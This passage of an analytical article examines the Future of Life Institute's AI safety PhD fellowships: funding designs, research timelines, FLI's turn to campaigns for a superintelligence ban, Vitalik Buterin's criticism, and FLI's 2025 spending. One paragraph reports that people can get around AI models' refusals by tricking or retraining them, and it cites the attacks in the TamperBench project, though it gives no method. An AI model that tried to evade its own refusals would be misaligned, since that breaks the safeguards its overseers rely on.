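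The advice for undergraduates only partly applies to PhD students, because someone who leaves a PhD after two years already has a bachelor's degree and some research experience. Treutlein, for example, seems to have lost little by leaving early for Anthropic.

Ord advises funders to spread money over a mix of projects, including some that will be useful only if there is plenty of time. In his July interview, he also lists two mistakes that bear on fellowships. One is treating uncertainty as a reason to carry on as usual, which counts against renewing a five-year program unchanged. The other is choosing the plan that would cause the least regret instead of the one expected to do the most good. A few PhDs therefore belong in the mix only if they are worth their cost, not because a funder would regret having none.

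### How could a funder reduce the risk?

A funder doesn't have to choose between a standard five-year award and no PhDs at all. The table compares four alternatives.

| Design | Main advantage | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Funding for students near completion | Research starts almost at once | New people in the field |
| Yearly renewal | The funder can stop early | Security for long or risky projects |
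| Paid leave for urgent projects | The student can help now and still return | Progress on the thesis, and perhaps the adviser's goodwill |
| Fellowships of a few months | Quick entry into safety work | Time to develop judgment, and a route to a professorship |

Funding students who are close to finishing works best if time is short. In the earlier model, with a median of three years left, the last two years of a PhD produce about 1.3 units of research. A new student produces the same amount over all five years, because so much of that work comes late. Funding the last two years would cost $100,000 in stipend and research money, compared with $250,000 for all five.

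The drawback is that fourth-year students usually have funding already, and a grant that merely replaces it achieves nothing. FLI's 2024 rule that current students had to show what its money would change is a useful safeguard. But switching into safety research late is difficult, because the student has to finish a thesis that may be on another subject.

Yearly renewal has limited value because switching awards helps only if the funder learns early that the short scenario is correct. In the model, a funder who learns this after one year gains about 0.6 units by canceling a new student's award and paying a trained researcher for the other four years, even if the student leaves the field. Switching after two years gains nothing, because by then the student is about to become productive.

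The threat of cancellation has drawbacks even if the funder never cancels an award. Students who have to justify their funding every year have a reason to choose projects with quick, safe results. Applicants with a funded offer from a university would also have less reason to accept an award the funder could cancel. Promising a full year's notice could reduce these problems, but the funder would then save less money by cancelling.

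Paid leave keeps more of the long-term value. A student might spend six months testing a new model for a government institute and then return to the thesis. Adding those six months to the end of the award would cost the funder $20,000 at FLI's stipend rate. Casper's residency at the British government's AI safety institute shows that this arrangement can work.

Students need their adviser's agreement to take leave. Foreign students in the US normally also have to stay enrolled to keep their visas, so they may have to do the project as an internship the university approves. FLI would also have to decide whether fellows could spend their leave at a company like Anthropic, whose safety jobs it considers harmful. If it refused, they would miss some of the most urgent projects and the best access to advanced models.

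Fellowships of a few months commit the least money per person, and they can still produce work that changes how people think about the field. Chen Yueh-Han, for example, led the study of automated researchers while in Anthropic's fellowship program. But such programs don't offer what *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* calls "stable multi-year employment", which can be the deciding factor for someone who needs a visa.

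A funder could also use a short fellowship as the first stage of a longer one. The funder would pay promising graduates to do research for four months, then help those who are ready for safety jobs to find them and offer PhD funding to those who need more training. It would know much more about each student before committing to five years of funding. But most American departments admit PhD students only once a year, so a badly timed first stage could delay the degree by a year.

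## How has FLI's own strategy changed, and why are the fellowships on hold?

FLI launched the fellowships in 2021 to get more people to do AI safety research. Five years later, its most visible work is a campaign to stop companies from building superintelligence, and it has paused fellowship applications while it reassesses the program. FLI hasn't said whether the change in strategy led to the pause.

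### From more researchers to more time

In 2021, the argument for the new grants was about careers. When Max Tegmark introduced them on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, he described how a grant early in his own career had changed it. By 2021 he was a professor at MIT, so his example is of a benefit that builds up over decades. It is weak evidence about the average grant, though, because his career was unusually successful.

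In March 2023 FLI published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that made it far better known than its research grants had. FLI asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months and to use the time to agree on safety rules. If they refused, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. A six-month pause might have helped people who were already doing safety research, but it is only a tenth of the length of a PhD fellowship. None of the leading developers paused, as Elon Musk had predicted when he signed.

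That November Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of FLI's five directors, said he no longer expected research to be enough. He had supported safety researchers for about a decade, and described them as doing AI companies' homework, but now thought "their research is not going to be there in time", Bordelon reported. Tallinn planned to keep funding research but to concentrate on regulation, educating lawmakers and perhaps hiring lobbyists. If he was right, new PhD students' research was even less likely to be ready in time, because they would start later than the researchers he had in mind.

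Tallinn was describing his own plans, and FLI's spokesperson didn't comment on them to Bordelon. His later giving fits what he said. *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) describes the priorities of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances and which planned to give away $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 round. The fund wants "restrictive" projects, such as speed limits on training runs, liability laws and global off switches, and "constructive" ones, such as AI with measurable safety guarantees and hardware that can shut itself down. Much of the constructive work still needs technical researchers.

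Tallinn also led an early investment round in Anthropic and is one of its largest shareholders, according to Shapira. FLI asks its fellows to give away half of any stock they earn at Anthropic within the terms of the pledge, but it has no comparable public rule for its directors' investments. It says Tallinn follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the rest of the board.

FLI had some reason to think that political work could produce results sooner than a PhD. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and negotiators agreed on its main terms less than three years later, in December 2023. FLI's lobbyists helped get rules for general-purpose AI models into the law, according to Bordelon, although many other groups were also lobbying on it.

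### A proposed ban and a PhD deadline, a month apart

In October 2025 FLI published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. In an accompanying poll, 64 percent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable.

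Anthony Aguirre, now FLI's chief executive, warned at the time that "time is running out" and that superintelligence could arrive in as little as one to two years. He was probably describing an early possibility, not the most likely date. The median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was then June 2033.

FLI was taking applications for five-year PhD fellowships until 21 November 2025, about a month after Aguirre's warning. It could be paying the students it chose until 2031, four years after the end of the period he mentioned.

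The two positions are compatible if the ban gives researchers enough time for a new fellowship to regain much of its value. FLI also wants a scientific consensus before the ban is lifted. Researchers would have to reach that consensus, and their judgment would carry more weight if they owned no stock in AI companies. But if the campaign fails and Aguirre's early date is right, a student who started in 2026 may still be taking courses when superintelligence arrives.

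In March 2026 FLI organized the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose supporters include the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the American Federation of Teachers. Its five principles cover human control, concentration of power, human experience, individual liberty and AI companies' accountability. The supporters want a ban on superintelligence until developers prove it safe, mandatory testing of consumer AI systems before release, and criminal liability for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. More than a million people had signed the declaration by September.

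FLI's political work now also covers harms that are already happening. In the month of the declaration, Florida Governor Ron DeSantis told state agencies to work with FLI on training crisis counselors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. In early December, FLI's home page featured four recent projects, none of which trains researchers: the declaration, a one-day assembly in Washington, a campaign called Protect What's Human, and an index that rates AI companies on safety.

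The text on FLI's fellowship page reflects an older strategy, one that conflicts with a ban on superintelligence. FLI writes there that the research "may take decades" and that the way to a safer future is "not to impede the development of this new technology" but to gain the wisdom to handle it through safety research.

The same passage lists verification, validity, security and control as technical areas that need work. FLI used those four headings in a research agenda it circulated in 2015, so the passage may be about a decade old and is poor evidence of what FLI's leaders now think about timelines. Still, FLI has left it on the page where it announces the pause.

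### Buterin's objection

On 13 March 2026, Vitalik Buterin wrote on X that FLI's work had moved away from what he meant to support. According to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires*, FLI had shown him a "comprehensive roadmap" in 2021. The roadmap covered all the major existential risks, including those from biology and nuclear weapons. It also included work for peace and on what he called "pro-epistemics", which means helping people find the truth when others are trying to mislead them. Buterin said FLI had since turned to cultural and political action.

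According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, FLI's reason was that AGI had changed the situation since 2021 and that it needed to counter AI companies' lobbying money. FLI spokesperson Ben Cumming had made a similar point to Bordelon in 2024, calling FLI's efforts modest next to Big Tech's campaign against regulation.

Buterin worries that a well-funded political campaign can "solve problems in a way that is both authoritarian and fragile", even when nobody intends it. He says that FLI's main approach to preventing engineered diseases is to make AI models and biological synthesis machines refuse dangerous requests. People can get around those refusals by tricking a model or retraining it, so anyone who relies on this approach may then want to ban open-source AI, and later to help one trusted company stay ahead of all the others. Buterin thinks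 this would make enemies of the rest of the world.

The technical part of his argument is sound, as the attacks in TamperBench, the project that FLI's own fellow Zhijing Jin worked on, showed.

The political part fits FLI less well. According to Bordelon, FLI has favored licenses for AI development and limits on open-source models. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell warned that such rules could protect the leading companies from smaller rivals, but the ban FLI proposes would apply to every company. FLI also doesn't seem to be backing one "good-guy" company, since it discourages its fellows from working even at Anthropic, which presents itself as especially concerned with safety.

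Buterin takes the danger from AI seriously. In November 2023 he wrote that AI could "end humanity for good", and in his March post he praised the Pro-Human AI Declaration. He prefers to fund technology that helps people defend themselves. According to CryptoPotato, he recently committed about $40 million to research on secure hardware and systems.

FLI followed parts of the 2021 roadmap. Its grant to the Improve the News Foundation that year fits the "pro-epistemics" part, and it later funded research on nuclear war. It had no obligation to follow the rest, since the gift was unconditional. FLI writes on its finances page that Buterin "has no formal or informal role in our decision-making".

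Neither Bitcoinist nor CryptoPotato reports any criticism of the fellowships. The work Buterin now funds is closer to paying students to do technical research than to running a national political campaign.

### Did the money move as well?

FLI's spending in 2025 gives a rough idea of its priorities. The shares are rounded.

| Category | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | $26.7 million | 58% |
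| Contract and professional fees | $6.5 million | 14% |
| Media and outreach | $5.8 million | 13% |
| Personnel | $5.0 million | 11% |
| Events and travel | $1.7 million | 4% |
| Office and other expenses | $0.5 million | 1% |

In one year, FLI's media and outreach cost about eight and a half times as much as a year's stipends for all 17 technical PhD fellows. That spending was at least half of what all 26 fellowships will probably cost over a decade.

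The full cost of FLI's outreach was higher, because some staff, contractors and events also serve that purpose. FLI spent $17.6 million on its programs in 2025, excluding grants and general administration, so its outreach cost between $5.8 million and $17.6 million, not counting grants to other campaign groups.

FLI's spending on everything other than grants rose from $2.6 million in 2021 to $7.1 million in 2023, $10.1 million in 2024 and $19.5 million in 2025. Grants grew even faster in 2025, rising from 42 percent of total spending in 2024 to 58 percent, so FLI did not shift its overall budget from grants to outreach.

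The shift may have been in what FLI's grants fund. Its 2024 grants went mostly to institutions and policy work, and its 2025 figures don't separate training from advocacy. FLI may also pay for the fellowships through a donor-advised fund, in which case most of their cost wouldn't appear in this table.

FLI spent $180,000 lobbying Congress in 2023, according to Bordelon, or about 1 percent of its spending that year. As a charity, it can spend no more than $1 million a year on lobbying. But US tax law generally counts only attempts to influence particular legislation as lobbying, so FLI can spend much more on telling the public that superintelligence is dangerous.

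FLI also didn't need to close the fellowships to pay for its campaigns. Not counting tuition, three new PhD students would cost about a third of 1 percent of what FLI spent in 2025.

### What FLI has said about the pause

FLI writes on its fellowship pages that it "will not be accepting applications for Fellowships in the fall of 2026" because it is "taking a pause to reflect on the program and reassess its direction". It says it has no timeline to share for reopening applications. Nothing in the notice suggests that FLI considers the program a failure, and it says it is "immensely proud" of what the fellows have accomplished.

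FLI probably posted the notice between January and May 2026. The last postdoctoral deadline was 5 January, and a search index dates a copy of FLI's PhD page with the notice to 31 May, though such dates can be wrong. An earlier version of the page has the notice but doesn't list the class of 2026, so FLI seems to have announced the pause before it listed its newest fellows. If the May date is right, FLI decided on the pause before that summer's experiments on automated research and before the AI Futures Project's November forecast.

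The notice is only about new applications, and in it FLI doesn't mention current fellows. PhD fellows will probably keep their funding, because FLI still describes their award as five years of tuition and fees, and it listed three technical students under 2026 after announcing the pause. If the two postdocs in the class of 2024 are still fellows, their funding is less secure, because FLI renews it one year at a time.

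### Possible reasons

FLI has said only that it wants to reassess the program, so any fuller explanation is a guess. Short timelines are an obvious candidate, since a student who starts in fall 2027 will hardly have begun if superintelligence arrives as early as Aguirre warned it could. But Aguirre gave that warning while FLI was taking applications, and FLI still chose new fellows. Short timelines explain the pause only if FLI became more worried over the next few months or was slow to change its plans. In early 2026, some forecasters did move their predicted dates closer.

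A preference for advocacy fits the timing better, because FLI launched the declaration in March 2026, around when it probably decided to pause the fellowships. The fellowships use little of FLI's money, but choosing fellows and following their progress take staff time, and FLI had only about two dozen employees in 2024, according to Bordelon.

A full selection process is harder to justify when it yields only a handful of students and, lately, no postdocs, so a funder might reasonably pause to rethink it. But the PhD classes had been small since 2023, and FLI had kept the program going.

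The company-job pledge suggests that FLI was also unhappy with where its fellows went to work. Half of the first class took jobs at AI companies whose work FLI considers harmful, and by November 2025 FLI was asking new fellows to agree to the pledge. It may have put the fellowships on hold because it decided that the pledge wasn't enough or put off too many good applicants. FLI hasn't published the application figures that would help settle this.

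A connection to Buterin's post is possible but unlikely. The post came out in the same few months, and two of the fellowships are named after him. But he was objecting to FLI's politics, so closing a technical research program would be an odd response to his criticism.

Several of these reasons may have contributed. If FLI reopens the program, its new terms could help show which mattered most. Shorter awards for experienced researchers would suggest that timelines were the main reason, and a stricter pledge would suggest it was concern about company jobs.

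New fellows would start about a year after FLI reopens applications, because PhD applicants usually apply in the fall and start the following year. FLI is therefore unlikely to have a class that starts in fall 2027. If it takes applications again in fall 2027, those students would start in 2028, and their five years of funding would end in 2033.
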